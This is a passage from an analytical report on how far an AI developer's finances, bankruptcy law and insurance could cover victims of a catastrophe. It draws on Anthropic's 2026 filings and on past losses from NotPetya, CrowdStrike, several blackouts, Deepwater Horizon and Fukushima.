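The total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under deals with no fixed amount, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). Most of that is for Google's chips.

The largest commitments to individual suppliers, drawn from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) and the reports on the October filing, are these:

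| Supplier | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $161 billion | Equipment leases |
| Google | about $121 billion | Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion, through 2029 | Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, starting in 2027 |
| Amazon | about $110 billion, until 2036 | Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity |
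| Nscale and Lambda | up to $86 billion, until 2033 and 2034 | Rental of Nvidia chips |
| Microsoft | about $31 billion | Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity |

Anthropic has no right to cancel most of its cloud computing agreements. Ending the SpaceX contract would cut the total by at most $120.5 billion, to about $780 billion.

Only $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion is due in the year to September 2027, and in normal times revenue could cover that. At the rate of October 2026, Anthropic's sales would bring in $81 billion over a year, although it also has salaries and other costs to pay. After a disaster, those sales might not continue. Five customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can leave at any time. If all sales stopped for a year and Anthropic paid only the $70.7 billion, its $237 billion would shrink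 to about $166 billion.

Many of Anthropic's suppliers are also investors, and they might let it pay late to protect the value of their shares. These ties also make the company's funds look more secure than they are. Most of the buyers in the $26 billion private placement sell Anthropic chips or computing power, so some of the money they invest will go back to them as payment.

### How victims and suppliers share a bankrupt developer's assets

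A developer that owed more than it could pay would probably file for bankruptcy. A court would then divide its assets among its creditors in the order set by American law. Lenders with security over particular assets come first, up to the value of those assets. The costs of the bankruptcy itself come next, including any computing power the company uses during the process. Most accident victims and most suppliers with broken contracts belong to the next large group, the general unsecured creditors, who each receive the same fraction of what they are owed. Shareholders come last and usually get nothing.

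A bankrupt company can also abandon a contract that has no cancellation clause, which stops future bills. The supplier can then claim damages as if the company had broken the contract just before the bankruptcy, and this claim competes with the victims' claims.

Suppose a developer has $100 billion of assets and owes $200 billion in damages to victims and $200 billion to suppliers, and the two groups rank equally. Each would receive 25 cents per dollar owed, so the victims would get $50 billion. If the developer owed the suppliers nothing, the victims would get $100 billion. If it owed both groups and also had $40 billion of debt secured on its assets, the secured lenders would be paid first. That would leave $60 billion to share, and the victims would get 15 cents per dollar, or $30 billion.

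In general, if A is what remains after secured debt and bankruptcy costs, D the damages owed to victims and S the other unsecured claims, then in a bankruptcy where D + S exceeds A,

victims' payment = A · D / (D + S)

The earlier formula, min(L, C, A), gives the most that victims could receive, because it assumes they could collect all of the firm's means. Even with a low cap, they could receive less if other creditors also had claims. With a $16 billion cap, the developer with $100 billion could pay the victims six times over. But if the disaster also destroyed its business and it abandoned $200 billion of contracts, the victims would have $16 billion of the $216 billion in claims and would receive only about $7.4 billion. A low cap would reduce both the damages victims could claim and their share of the assets.

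Suppliers' claims would probably be much smaller than the $780 billion in commitments that Anthropic cannot easily cancel. A supplier can claim only what it loses, and a cloud company that rents the same chips to another customer at the same price loses little. Computing power was scarce enough in the third quarter of 2026 that Anthropic paid well above its usual rates for $5 billion of short-term capacity. Some contracts also cover data centres that have not been built yet. Bankruptcy law limits a landlord's claim on a lease of land or buildings to at most three years of future rent, plus any arrears, but this limit does not apply to leases of chips.

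However, demand for chips could fall just when a developer fails. If a disaster led governments or customers to restrict the use of AI, other developers would need less computing power. Lenders already want protection against a failed lease. In a $63 billion deal, a new company will buy Broadcom equipment with money from banks and Blackstone, and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom will pay the difference. For example, if $50 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $16.25 billion. Its total exposure could reach about $43 billion, according to UA.News. The guarantee protects the lenders but does not help victims, because Broadcom could normally reclaim the money from what is left of Anthropic.

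Anthropic may also issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom to cover lease payments, at 9% interest, or 13% if it misses revenue conditions. This saves cash now, but any notes still unconverted when a disaster happened would add to the claims against the company.

Liability insurance can spare victims from competing with suppliers for payment, because courts generally reserve the payout for the people the insured company harmed. That strengthens the case for compulsory cover, if insurers will sell it. Mint reports that Anthropic warned investors that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for it to insure. Anthropic's terms of service also limit its liability, but these bind only its customers, and most victims of a blackout or an epidemic would never have agreed to them.

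### How far market value moves without an accident

Anthropic's market value is several times its liquid funds, so its ability to pay depends heavily on how much of that value it could turn into cash. In May 2026 investors in a private funding round valued the company at $965 billion. By early October prospective buyers of its shares thought a fair value might be as high as $2 trillion. They lowered their estimate to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances later that month. On November 5 the Nasdaq 100, an index of large Nasdaq-listed companies, fell 6.4%, and the values under discussion fell to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion, with some investors considering $1.1 trillion.

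In about a month, and without any disaster, the expected value had fallen by $700 billion or more, around three times the liquid funds that Anthropic would have after its listing. These were informal estimates by people who wanted to buy cheaply, so they may overstate the fall.

The value partly recovered at the listing, but the size of the recovery depends on which shares are counted. At $83 a share, the shares in existence were worth about $1.1 trillion. The diluted value, which also counts stock options and shares promised to employees, was about $1.5 trillion. The press reports do not say which measure the earlier estimates used. If they used the diluted value, as seems likely, the listing price recovered about a third of the fall, and comparing $2 trillion in October with $1.1 trillion at listing would make the decline look much larger than it was.

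On the first day of trading the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at about $97.17. At the closing price, the existing shares were worth $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion diluted. Their value had fallen by about $190 billion during the day, more than all the liquid funds Anthropic had held in September. Analysts disagreed widely about the shares' value. Morningstar estimated a fair value of $92 a share, while Melius Research set a two-year target of $155.

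The share price also reflects only the few shares being traded. The 980 million shares in the public sale were about 7% of all shares, and most other holders could not sell at first. If Anthropic had tried to sell several times as many, it would probably have had to accept a lower price. Even under good conditions, the largest listing on record and the private placement together raised cash equal to only about 7% of the company's diluted value.

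After a disaster, the most a developer could raise from new investors is what its business would then be worth, leaving aside its debts to victims. If investors thought the business could still earn profits worth $1 trillion and victims were owed $300 billion, they could supply the $300 billion in return for new shares and still expect a gain. If the disaster had cut the value of the business to $200 billion, they would refuse, because they would be putting in $300 billion for shares in a business worth less than that. The value after a disaster could be far lower than the value before it, as BP's was after its 2010 oil spill.

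Borrowing would be difficult for the same reason. Even before any accident, Anthropic's bonds were rated BB+, one step below investment grade, and its junior debt, which ranks behind its other debt, seemed to trade at around 8.5%, according to thezvi. A lender financing the costs of a catastrophe would probably demand security over the company's remaining assets, leaving less for any victims whose claims the loan did not cover.

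## Losses from cyberattacks and power failures

A bad software update or a failed power line can stop thousands of companies from working within hours. Courts have made those responsible for such failures pay little or nothing. Estimates of the harm come from economists, insurance modellers and the victims' own accounts. The highest estimate for a single event can be 30 times the lowest.

### NotPetya and the firms it stopped

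On June 27, 2017, hackers from Russia's military intelligence service released malware now known as NotPetya to cripple Ukrainian computer networks. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) describes how they hid it in M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian companies used for tax reporting. The malware then spread without human help. It used a leaked American spying tool to enter computers that lacked a recent Microsoft security fix, then collected passwords from their memory and used them to enter computers that had the fix. Infected computers displayed a ransom demand, but the attackers kept no record of the decryption codes, so victims could not recover their data by paying.

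The malware reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers over ten days. Its staff handled 80% of the usual volume manually, but it still lost about $300 million. FedEx lost $400 million, mostly because its European subsidiary TNT Express could not process orders normally. Merck, an American drug company, could not supply some of its vaccines and put its 2017 loss at about $670 million. These sums combine lost revenue with repair costs. With five smaller losses, the total for the eight listed companies in the study was $1.8 billion.

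The true total must be higher, because the researchers left out companies in Ukraine and Russia, private companies, hospitals and government agencies. They also left out Saint-Gobain, a French building-materials company that lost about $384 million, because they lacked data on its customers. ESET, which sells antivirus software, estimated that 80% of the damage occurred in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). If that share refers to money, the worldwide loss was at least $9 billion, but ESET may have been counting infected computers.

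The best-known estimate of the damage from NotPetya is $10 billion, which press reports attribute to the White House. In public, the White House press secretary said only that the attack had caused "billions of dollars in damage", as ITPro's *NotPetya ransomware* reported in describing the February 2018 statement. Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, later confirmed the $10 billion figure to a journalist. It is plausible as an order of magnitude, but nobody outside the government can check what it includes because the White House has not published a calculation.

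### What the victims' customers lost

Crosignani and colleagues also estimated how much the attack harmed companies that the malware never infected. They identified 233 customers of the eight firms and compared the change in each customer's profits with the change at similar firms that none of the eight supplied. In their example, one American maker of medical equipment ships with Maersk and another ships with Evergreen, which the malware did not infect. If the two makers' profits moved together before June 2017 and diverged afterwards, the attack probably caused the difference.

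The customers' yearly profits, as a share of assets, fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to the comparison firms. They fell by 2.9 points among customers with four or fewer suppliers in the affected industry, but did not fall among those with at least five. The researchers found no significant effect on the eight firms' own suppliers or on the customers' customers.

Crosignani and colleagues derive from these results what they call a conservative estimate of $7.3 billion in lost profits, four times what the eight firms reported. Their summary data imply that the customers together earned about $558 billion a year and owned about $9.1 trillion in assets. They apparently reached $7.3 billion by taking 1.3% of the profits. But the regression measured the fall in profits as a share of assets, and 1.3% of the assets is $118 billion.

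A loss of $118 billion is hard to believe, because the regression gives small and large companies equal weight, and large companies probably lost a smaller share of their assets. The study is therefore good evidence that the harm spread to customers, but much weaker evidence of how much they lost. Even with the cautious conversion, statistical error leaves a range from less than $1 billion to about $14 billion.

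Victims had no realistic way to collect from the Russian military. The customers would have had weak claims even against a defendant who could pay, because they lost income without any damage to their own property. If the $7.3 billion estimate is right, about 80% of the measured harm was lost income of this kind.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike, an American security company, caused a comparable disruption by accident on July 19, 2024, when a faulty update to its Falcon software crashed Windows computers around the world. Five days later, the insurance firm Parametrix estimated the direct loss to the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, at $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft (*CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion*, 2024).

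Parametrix based its estimate on its monitoring of the online services of about 6,000 technology businesses and its experience of what interruptions cost. It judged that the outage affected 125 of the 500 companies, at an average of about $44 million each. Healthcare companies lost $1.9 billion, banks $1.1 billion and the six airlines about $860 million. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* explains that "direct" losses are lost revenue and added expenses. The estimate omits smaller companies, foreign companies, public bodies and the time that stranded passengers lost.

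The airline figure is also uncertain because Parametrix published it before anyone had final accounts. Delta Air Lines alone later claimed $500 million. If both numbers were right, the other five airlines lost only $360 million in total. That is possible, because Delta took much longer than other large carriers to resume normal operations.

Parametrix expected cyber policies to cover only 10% to 20% of its estimate of the damage, or $540 million to $1.08 billion, because many large companies had agreed to bear the first part of any loss themselves and their policy limits were low compared with the harm. CyberCube, which models cyber risks for insurers, put the insured loss across the whole market at $400 million to $1.5 billion, according to CIO Dive. Even so, the event could have been the cyber insurance industry's worst single loss in 20 years.

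### What CrowdStrike's customers could claim

CrowdStrike's standard contract limits its liability to the fees a customer has paid. Elizabeth Burgin Waller, a lawyer who advises companies on cybersecurity, told Business Insider that customers on these terms could expect no more than a refund. A cap set by contract can be far lower than any cap in a statute. Large customers can negotiate other terms, but their losses may still far exceed what CrowdStrike owes them. According to Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024), a lawyer for CrowdStrike put its liability to Delta at less than $10 million, which is at most 2% of the loss Delta claimed.

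Courts often refuse to apply such limits when the supplier was grossly negligent. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta to try to prove that CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). A year later the two sides were still gathering evidence.

Airline passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, so the limit on fees did not bind them. They sued for negligence, but a federal court held in June 2025 that the Airline Deregulation Act, which stops states from regulating airline services, also blocked claims against an airline's software supplier. CrowdStrike reports that an appeals court upheld the decision in May 2026. An AI developer whose model grounded flights might have the same defence, unless Congress changed the law.

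CrowdStrike's own expenses from the outage, after insurance, totaled about $196 million by April 2026, less than 4% of Parametrix's estimate. They were $60.1 million in the financial year to January 2025 and $117.7 million in the following year, according to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, and another $18.1 million in the three months to April 2026. The total includes lawyers' fees, which don't compensate victims, but leaves out concessions that CrowdStrike made to keep customers. The company describes its settlement offers to customers as immaterial in amount and says its insurance will cover them entirely, but Delta could still win a large judgment.

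Some large customers may have recovered more than these accounts suggest. In July 2026, United Airlines' cyber insurer told a federal court that third parties had already fully compensated the airline for its claimed losses, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. The insurer has an interest in saying so because it is trying to avoid paying.

### The value of lost load

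For power failures, economists often start from the electricity that people did not receive. They multiply it by the value of lost load, which is an estimate of what a missing megawatt-hour (MWh) costs the people who would have used it:

loss = average power cut off × hours × value of lost load

In February 2021 extreme cold in Texas froze equipment at power plants of every type while demand for heating surged. The resulting power cuts stopped wells and compressors that supplied gas to the plants, which then had even less fuel. Nearly 4 million customers, representing more than 11 million people, lost power. Golding, Kumar and Mertens, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, apply the formula to this blackout in *Cost of Texas’ 2021 deep freeze justifies weatherization*.

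The grid operator cut off an average of about 14,000 megawatts for 70.5 hours, so customers went without about 987,000 MWh. The economists valued each missing MWh at $6,733 for firms and $117.60 for households, for a total of $4.3 billion. They calculated the value for firms by treating electricity as an input to production and estimating how much output is lost without it.

The source does not split the missing electricity between firms and households, but the $4.3 billion total implies that firms would have used about 64% of it. Firms' losses make up almost all of that total. Households' losses come to about $40 million, or less than $4 for each of the 11 million people who lost power.

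Four dollars is far too little for several days without heating in freezing weather, because it values the power at $117.60 per MWh, which is close to the ordinary retail price of electricity in Texas. Quartz describes the value of lost load as what customers would be willing to pay for the power, and people in a freezing house would pay much more than the usual price to keep the heating on. Economists can measure willingness to pay with surveys, but answers vary with the season, the time of day and the length of the blackout.

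### Why other estimates for Texas are 20 or 30 times higher

The most often quoted loss estimate for the Texas disaster is $80 billion to $130 billion. News reports and official documents commonly credit it to the Dallas Fed, but Golding and colleagues only quote it, as a range of early estimates with "significant uncertainty". Later publications have repeated it without adding independent evidence. For example, *Winter Storm Uri 2021* (Donald, 2021), an article from the Texas Comptroller's office, attributes the range to sources the Dallas Fed cited. Within about a week of the storm, Chuck Watson, a disaster modeller at Enki Research, put the losses at up to $90 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Most of Texas Deep Freeze $90 Billion in Losses Avoidable, Modeler Says* (2021).

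The estimates differ mainly in what they include. The $4.3 billion covers only the value of the electricity that people went without. The larger estimates also include lasting damage to homes and businesses, such as burst pipes, and indirect losses as the disruption spread through the economy. They cover the whole storm, so they also include harm that the cold and ice would have caused even with the power on. If victims sued over the blackout, a court would have to separate that harm from the rest.

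Insured losses are easier to measure because insurers can count claims. For Texas they were between $10 billion and $20 billion, at least twice the lost-load figure of $4.3 billion, which is therefore clearly too low as an estimate of all the harm. The insured losses don't confirm the $130 billion estimate, though, because that total would require uninsured losses at least five times as large.

The choice between these numbers affects how much prevention seems worthwhile. Golding and colleagues assume that such cold occurs about once a decade, so by their measure Texas should spend up to $430 million a year to prevent a repeat. At $80 billion per disaster, the same reasoning would justify up to $8 billion a year, if the measures prevented the whole loss. Winterising the state's oil and gas wells would cost $85 million to $200 million a year, so it would be worthwhile by either number.

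Suing over the blackout was difficult. In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court held that the grid operator, ERCOT, has sovereign immunity, which protects governments from lawsuits. Elsewhere in the United States, utilities' terms of service commonly exclude liability for blackouts caused by ordinary carelessness. If an AI system caused the same blackout, its developer would probably have neither protection against lawsuits from people who are not its customers.

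### The blackouts of 2003 and 2025

On August 14, 2003, power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees and shut down. A software fault had silenced the alarms in the local utility's control room, so operators did not react in time. The failure spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. About 50 million people lost power, some for up to four days. The US–Canadian task force that investigated the blackout reported cost estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion for the United States alone, or very roughly $7 billion to $18 billion in 2026 prices.

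Two consultancies had reached totals within that range by different methods. Anderson Economic Group added up lost earnings, spoiled goods and extra costs for utilities and governments to get about $6.4 billion. ICF used the value of lost load, which it set at roughly 100 times the retail price of electricity, to get $7 billion to $10 billion. If Golding and colleagues had used ICF's ratio for Texan households, their estimate of household losses would have been about $4 billion instead of $40 million. Their total for Texas would have nearly doubled but remained far below $80 billion.

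On April 28, 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds, after a rise in voltage made generators disconnect one after another. Most customers had electricity again by the next morning. Spain's main employers' association put the cost at about €1.6 billion, and analysts at the bank RBC put it between €2.25 billion and €4.5 billion. Both were quick estimates, mostly of lost output.

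| Blackout | People without power | Length | Estimated loss | Loss per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North-eastern America, 2003 | about 50 million, of whom roughly 40 million in the US | up to four days | $4 billion to $10 billion (US only) | $100 to $250 |
| Texas, 2021, lost load only | 11 million | about three days | $4.3 billion | about $390 |
| Texas, 2021, whole storm | 11 million | about three days | $80 billion to $130 billion | $7,300 to $11,800 |
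| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | nearly 60 million | less than a day | €1.6 billion to €4.5 billion | about €27 to €77 |

The amounts are not adjusted for inflation. The Texas figures per person depend on who counts as having lost power. In a University of Houston survey that Donald cites, 69% of Texans, or about 20 million people, said they had lost it at some point that week. Using that number would nearly halve both Texas figures per person. The whole-storm figure would still be many times higher than those for the other two blackouts, but the lost-load figure would fall to about $215, within the range for the 2003 blackout.

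### How duration and physical damage raise the total

Real losses from a blackout do not grow in proportion to its length, although the lost-load formula calculates them that way. After a few hours without power, a factory can often make up the lost production with overtime, and shoppers postpone their purchases to the next day. Similarly, after NotPetya, Beiersdorf, a German maker of skin-care products, said that €35 million of its sales had moved from the second quarter of 2017 to the third. Counting every delayed sale as lost therefore overstates the losses from a short disruption.

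Businesses find it harder to catch up after a long outage. Stocks run out, food spoils, backup generators need more fuel and customers look for other suppliers. Crosignani and colleagues found that customers of the companies hit by NotPetya began signing up alternative suppliers within six months, and that by 2018 they were more likely to have dropped the affected supplier. A supplier dropped in this way continues to lose sales after its computers are working again.

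The two cyber events fit this pattern. CrowdStrike's faulty update cost 125 of the largest American companies an average of $44 million each. NotPetya cost the eight companies in the study an average of $227 million, about five times as much. CrowdStrike's update crashed computers but left their data intact, and many companies were working normally again within days. NotPetya made data permanently unreadable, and many of its victims had to halt operations for three to four weeks. The comparison is rough because the NotPetya study selected companies that had reported losses.

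Physical damage can make a disaster much more expensive even when the power soon returns. A family whose pipes have burst needs a plumber and perhaps a new floor, and must compete with thousands of other households for the same plumbers. Damage to the grid would also prolong the blackout, which is why estimated losses from modelled attacks that destroy generators or large transformers are higher than the losses from most past power failures.

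Physical damage also affects who can sue. A restaurant with a flooded kitchen could claim for the repairs and usually for the income it lost during them, unlike one that only had to close. Of the events described here, only the Texas storm has a published loss estimate well above the $16 billion Price-Anderson cap, and the recoverable part of that loss may have been much smaller.

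## What three disasters cost the firms held responsible

CrowdStrike's expenses from its outage came to less than $200 million. Three energy companies have each faced bills of more than $25 billion. BP paid for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill out of its own resources. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, went bankrupt over wildfires started by its equipment, and fire victims received about 71% of what they were owed. Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO) survived the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident because the Japanese state advanced it the money.

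| | BP | PG&E | TEPCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net assets before the disaster | $102 billion | about $19 billion | about ¥2.5 trillion ($30 billion) |
| Market value before the disaster | about $190 billion | about $35 billion before the 2017 fires, $25 billion before the 2018 fire | about ¥3.4 trillion ($41 billion) |
| Bill | about $65 billion before tax | more than $25 billion | ¥21.5 trillion to ¥23.4 trillion (government estimates) |
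| Bill divided by net assets | 0.6 | 1.3 | about 9 |

All amounts are in the prices of the time.

### BP's bill for Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, a well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. BP operated the well and owned 65% of it. Federal law at the time capped its liability for damages at $75 million, but BP said it would not rely on the cap. The waiver probably cost BP little, because a federal judge found in 2014 that it had been grossly negligent, which would have lifted the cap anyway.

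BP's *Annual Report and Form 20-F 2010* (2011) recorded a pre-tax charge of $40.9 billion for the spill. By July 2016 the total had reached $61.6 billion, and BP (2016) announced that it could now estimate all its remaining material liabilities. BP later raised its estimate for outstanding claims, and Soundings (2018) put the total at around $65 billion. That is about 60% more than the first year's charge.

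BP's $61.6 billion cost came to $44.0 billion after tax, so its shareholders did not bear all of it. Governments lost about $17.6 billion in tax that BP would otherwise have paid.

BP's $65 billion bill also includes costs that are not damages. BP paid for the cleanup, which the federal cap has never covered, and it paid large fines. For example, at the end of 2012 it recorded $3.85 billion for an agreement to settle federal criminal charges. The amount comparable to a liability cap is therefore less than $65 billion.

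### Where BP found the money

BP spent $17.7 billion in cash on the spill in 2010, although it had started the year with only about $8 billion in cash. It raised $17 billion by selling assets, including deposits on sales due to close in 2011. It also arranged extra credit and cancelled three quarterly dividends, which saved about $7.9 billion at 14 cents a share. Insurance covered almost none of the cost, because BP generally bought it only where a law or contract required it.

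BP's exploration and production division still made $30.9 billion before interest and tax in 2010, which helped limit the group's loss that year to $3.3 billion despite the $40.9 billion charge. The group's net assets fell by 6%, to $95.9 billion. Excluding changes in the value of its oil inventories, BP made a profit of $23.9 billion in 2011 and $12.0 billion in 2012.

BP could sell assets quickly because other companies wanted its oil fields. By early 2013 it had reached its target of $38 billion in sales, a year ahead of plan, IndustryWeek reported. The total passed $45 billion by 2016, according to Splash247's *BP says final cost of Deepwater Horizon disaster is $61.6bn*. These do not look like distress sales. In 2010, the exploration and production division recorded a net gain of $3.8 billion on disposals and revaluations, which means buyers on the whole paid more than book value. An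 oil field yields the same oil whoever owns it, but much of an AI developer's value is in know-how and staff that a buyer may not be able to keep.

Selling new shares would have been a much worse way to raise money. BP's market value fell by more than half, about $100 billion, within ten weeks of the accident. This loss was over twice what the spill eventually cost BP after tax. Investors did not know how large the bill would be, and some feared bankruptcy. BP's chief executive, Bob Dudley, later wrote that the crisis had threatened the company's existence.

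Investors disliked the uncertainty as well as the cost. BP's shares rose nearly 5% in London in July 2015, when the company agreed in principle to pay more than $18 billion to the federal government and the Gulf states, according to Fortune's *BP to pay $18 billion to settle all federal, state claims* (2015). They were still about a third below their pre-spill level.

### How payment over time increases ability to pay

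In April 2016 a court approved the final version of that settlement, worth $20.8 billion, which let BP pay the governments over time. Energy Voice (2017) reported that in early 2017 BP's finance chief expected total spill payments of $4.5 billion to $5.5 billion that year, about $2 billion in 2018 and a little over $1 billion a year from 2019. BP paid $1.2 billion in 2025, according to MarketBeat's *BP Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, and the payments continue into the early 2030s.

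Instalments can greatly increase what a firm is able to pay. Suppose it can raise an amount F at once and can then spare Y from its income each year for T years. At an interest rate r, the value today of everything it can pay is

A = F + Y · [1 − (1 + r)^(−T)] / r

A firm that can raise $20 billion immediately and spare $10 billion a year could pay about $30 billion within a year. Over 15 years, it could pay the equivalent of about $124 billion today, assuming 5% interest.

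A creditor who accepts instalments is in effect lending to the firm, and takes the risk that it will fail before the last payment. In BP's case, most of that risk fell on governments, which could wait for their money in a way that a family that has lost its house usually can't. In principle a bank could lend the firm the full amount up front and collect the instalments itself, but after a disaster banks may refuse or ask for very high interest.

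The result depends heavily on Y, the amount the firm can spare each year. If the disaster drives away customers and the same firm can spare only $2 billion a year, 15 years of instalments raise its ability to pay to just $41 billion. BP's customers kept buying oil at the world price, and few had reason to care which company had pumped it.

### What the spill's victims received

After a meeting with President Obama in 2010, BP set up a $20 billion trust to pay claims from people, businesses and governments. By the end of that year, nearly 469,000 claimants had filed and the trust had paid out $3.0 billion. Gizmodo's *BP’s Massive Oil Spill Bill Reveals the True Cost of Offshore Drilling* reported that a later court-supervised programme had paid more than $11 billion on nearly 200,000 claims by early 2018. That is about $55,000 per claim. Many of those claims were for lost income without any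 property damage, which the Oil Pollution Act allows and ordinary American negligence law usually does not. Without that statute, claimants could have recovered much less.

Some of the harm from the Deepwater Horizon spill, such as dead seabirds and oiled marshes, has no market price. A study in *Science* valued this harm at $17.2 billion, according to Kiderra (2017), in *Economists Price BP Oil Spill Damage to Natural Resources at $17.2 Billion*. The researchers asked a sample of Americans whether they would pay higher taxes for a programme to prevent a similar spill. Households were willing to pay $153 on average, according to WorkBoat's *New study pegs Deepwater Horizon spill damage*. The researchers multiplied this by the number of households the sample represented, which the total implies was about 112 million.

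The 2016 settlement provided up to $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources, about half of the survey's $17.2 billion. The settlement pays for restoring habitats, while the survey measures what people would give up to avoid the loss. The survey figure is also sensitive to method. Respondents do not have to pay the $153, and they may be expressing general anger about oil spills. Adding the $17.2 billion to BP's $65 billion would count some of the same damage twice.

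### Why estimates for Fukushima range from ¥21.5 trillion to ¥81 trillion

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and cut the power to its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese government's first cost estimates ranged from ¥5 trillion to ¥5.8 trillion. By 2013 the economy ministry expected ¥11 trillion, and in 2016 it raised its estimate to ¥21.5 trillion, or $187 billion at the time, according to WISE International's *The economic impacts of the Fukushima disaster*.

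| Cost, in trillions of yen | 2013 estimate | 2016 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 5.4 | 7.9 |
| Decontamination | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Interim storage of contaminated soil | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Dismantling the plant | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Total | 11.0 | 21.5 |

The cost of dismantling the plant grew fastest. Kageyama (2016) reported in *Costs Ballooning for Dismantling Fukushima Plant in Japan* that the ministry expected the work to cost several hundred billion yen a year. At ¥300 billion a year, 30 years of work would cost ¥9 trillion. TEPCO would have had to pay for this even if the accident had harmed no one outside the plant. The other three items are closer to what TEPCO owed the public, and they alone came to ¥13.5 trillion, more than five times its net assets.

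Guava News' *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Estimated to Cost ¥23.4 Trillion* (2026), a summary of a Kyodo opinion piece, gives a more recent total of ¥23.4 trillion, or about $156 billion at 150 yen to the dollar. Because the yen has weakened, that is less in dollars than the smaller estimate was worth in 2016.

In 2019 the Japan Center for Economic Research, a private think tank, put the total far higher, at ¥35 trillion to ¥81 trillion (then $315 billion to $728 billion), according to Komori's *Think tank puts cost to address nuke disaster up to 81 trillion*. Its estimate covers the same job over 40 years, so the gap comes from different assumptions about how Japan would do it. In the centre's *Accident Cleanup Costs Rising to 35-80 Trillion Yen in 40 Years*, the growing volume of contaminated water pushes the total above ¥80 trillion. The low figure assumes that Japan postpones dismantling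 and leaves the melted fuel inside the reactors. The government's estimate also leaves out the final disposal of the contaminated soil, for which no site exists.

Japan began releasing treated and diluted water into the sea in August 2023, which costs much less than the treatment assumed in the highest estimate, ¥81 trillion. That estimate is therefore probably out of date. The lower end of the range still deserves attention because the official estimate almost quadrupled in five years.

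None of these totals includes the cost of replacing the electricity from reactors that shut down across Japan after the accident. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) puts that cost at about ¥10 trillion over three years. Japanese society bore this cost, but a court would be unlikely to make TEPCO pay for another company's or the government's decision to keep an undamaged reactor closed.

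### How the Japanese state advances money to TEPCO

TEPCO's liability had no cap, but its net assets covered only a small fraction of the bill. The company would probably have gone bankrupt without large-scale government support, according to the U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*. That support comes mainly through a public corporation that Japan's parliament created in 2011.

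The government gives the corporation special bonds that pay no interest. When TEPCO needs money for compensation, the corporation cashes some of them and passes the money on. TEPCO records it as income, not as a loan, so its accounts show positive net assets. The corporation recovers the money over decades through yearly contributions from all of Japan's nuclear power companies, plus an additional one from TEPCO in years when its finances allow. The corporation hands these payments to the treasury.

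TEPCO therefore repays only part of what it receives. Other utilities, which had nothing to do with the accident, help pay for it and can pass much of their contribution on to customers. Taxpayers cover the interest, because the government borrows the money that it advances interest-free. India Environment Portal's *Fukushima nuclear crisis estimated to cost ¥11 trillion* reports that Kenichi Oshima, an environmental economist who studied the costs with Masafumi Yokemoto, concluded that the public would bear them through taxes and electricity bills.

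In 2012 the corporation also bought ¥1 trillion of new TEPCO shares, which gave it half the votes. The government plans to pay the ¥4 trillion cost of decontamination from the profit on these shares. To make that much, the corporation would have to sell them for ¥5 trillion. If the price never rises that far, taxpayers will probably have to cover the difference.

Japan Press Weekly (2016) reports Oshima's view that TEPCO should instead go into bankruptcy, so that its shareholders and the large banks that had lent to it would lose money before the public did. This follows the usual order of payment when a company fails, and it would have given lenders a reason to watch nuclear operators more closely. But TEPCO had about ¥5 trillion of bonds that ranked ahead of victims' claims under Japanese law. In a bankruptcy, bondholders could have taken most of what was left, and victims would have needed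 state money anyway. Even without a bankruptcy, TEPCO's shares had lost more than 90% of their value by mid-2012.

### The suit against TEPCO's former executives

In March 2012, some of TEPCO's shareholders sued its former managers on the company's behalf, eventually seeking more than ¥23 trillion. Any money would have gone to TEPCO, not directly to victims, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In July 2022, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay ¥13.3 trillion. The award covered the costs of decommissioning, compensation and decontamination, according to CNIC's *News Watch*. AFP's *Japan court rejects $92 bn damages verdict against Fukushima operator ex-bosses* (2025) describes the award as probably the largest ever in a Japanese civil case.

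The Tokyo High Court overturned the award on June 6, 2025. The shareholders had argued that the executives should have acted on a 2002 government earthquake assessment that pointed to a possible tsunami of more than 15 metres. The High Court found that the executives could not have foreseen the disaster, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). The shareholders have appealed to the Supreme Court.

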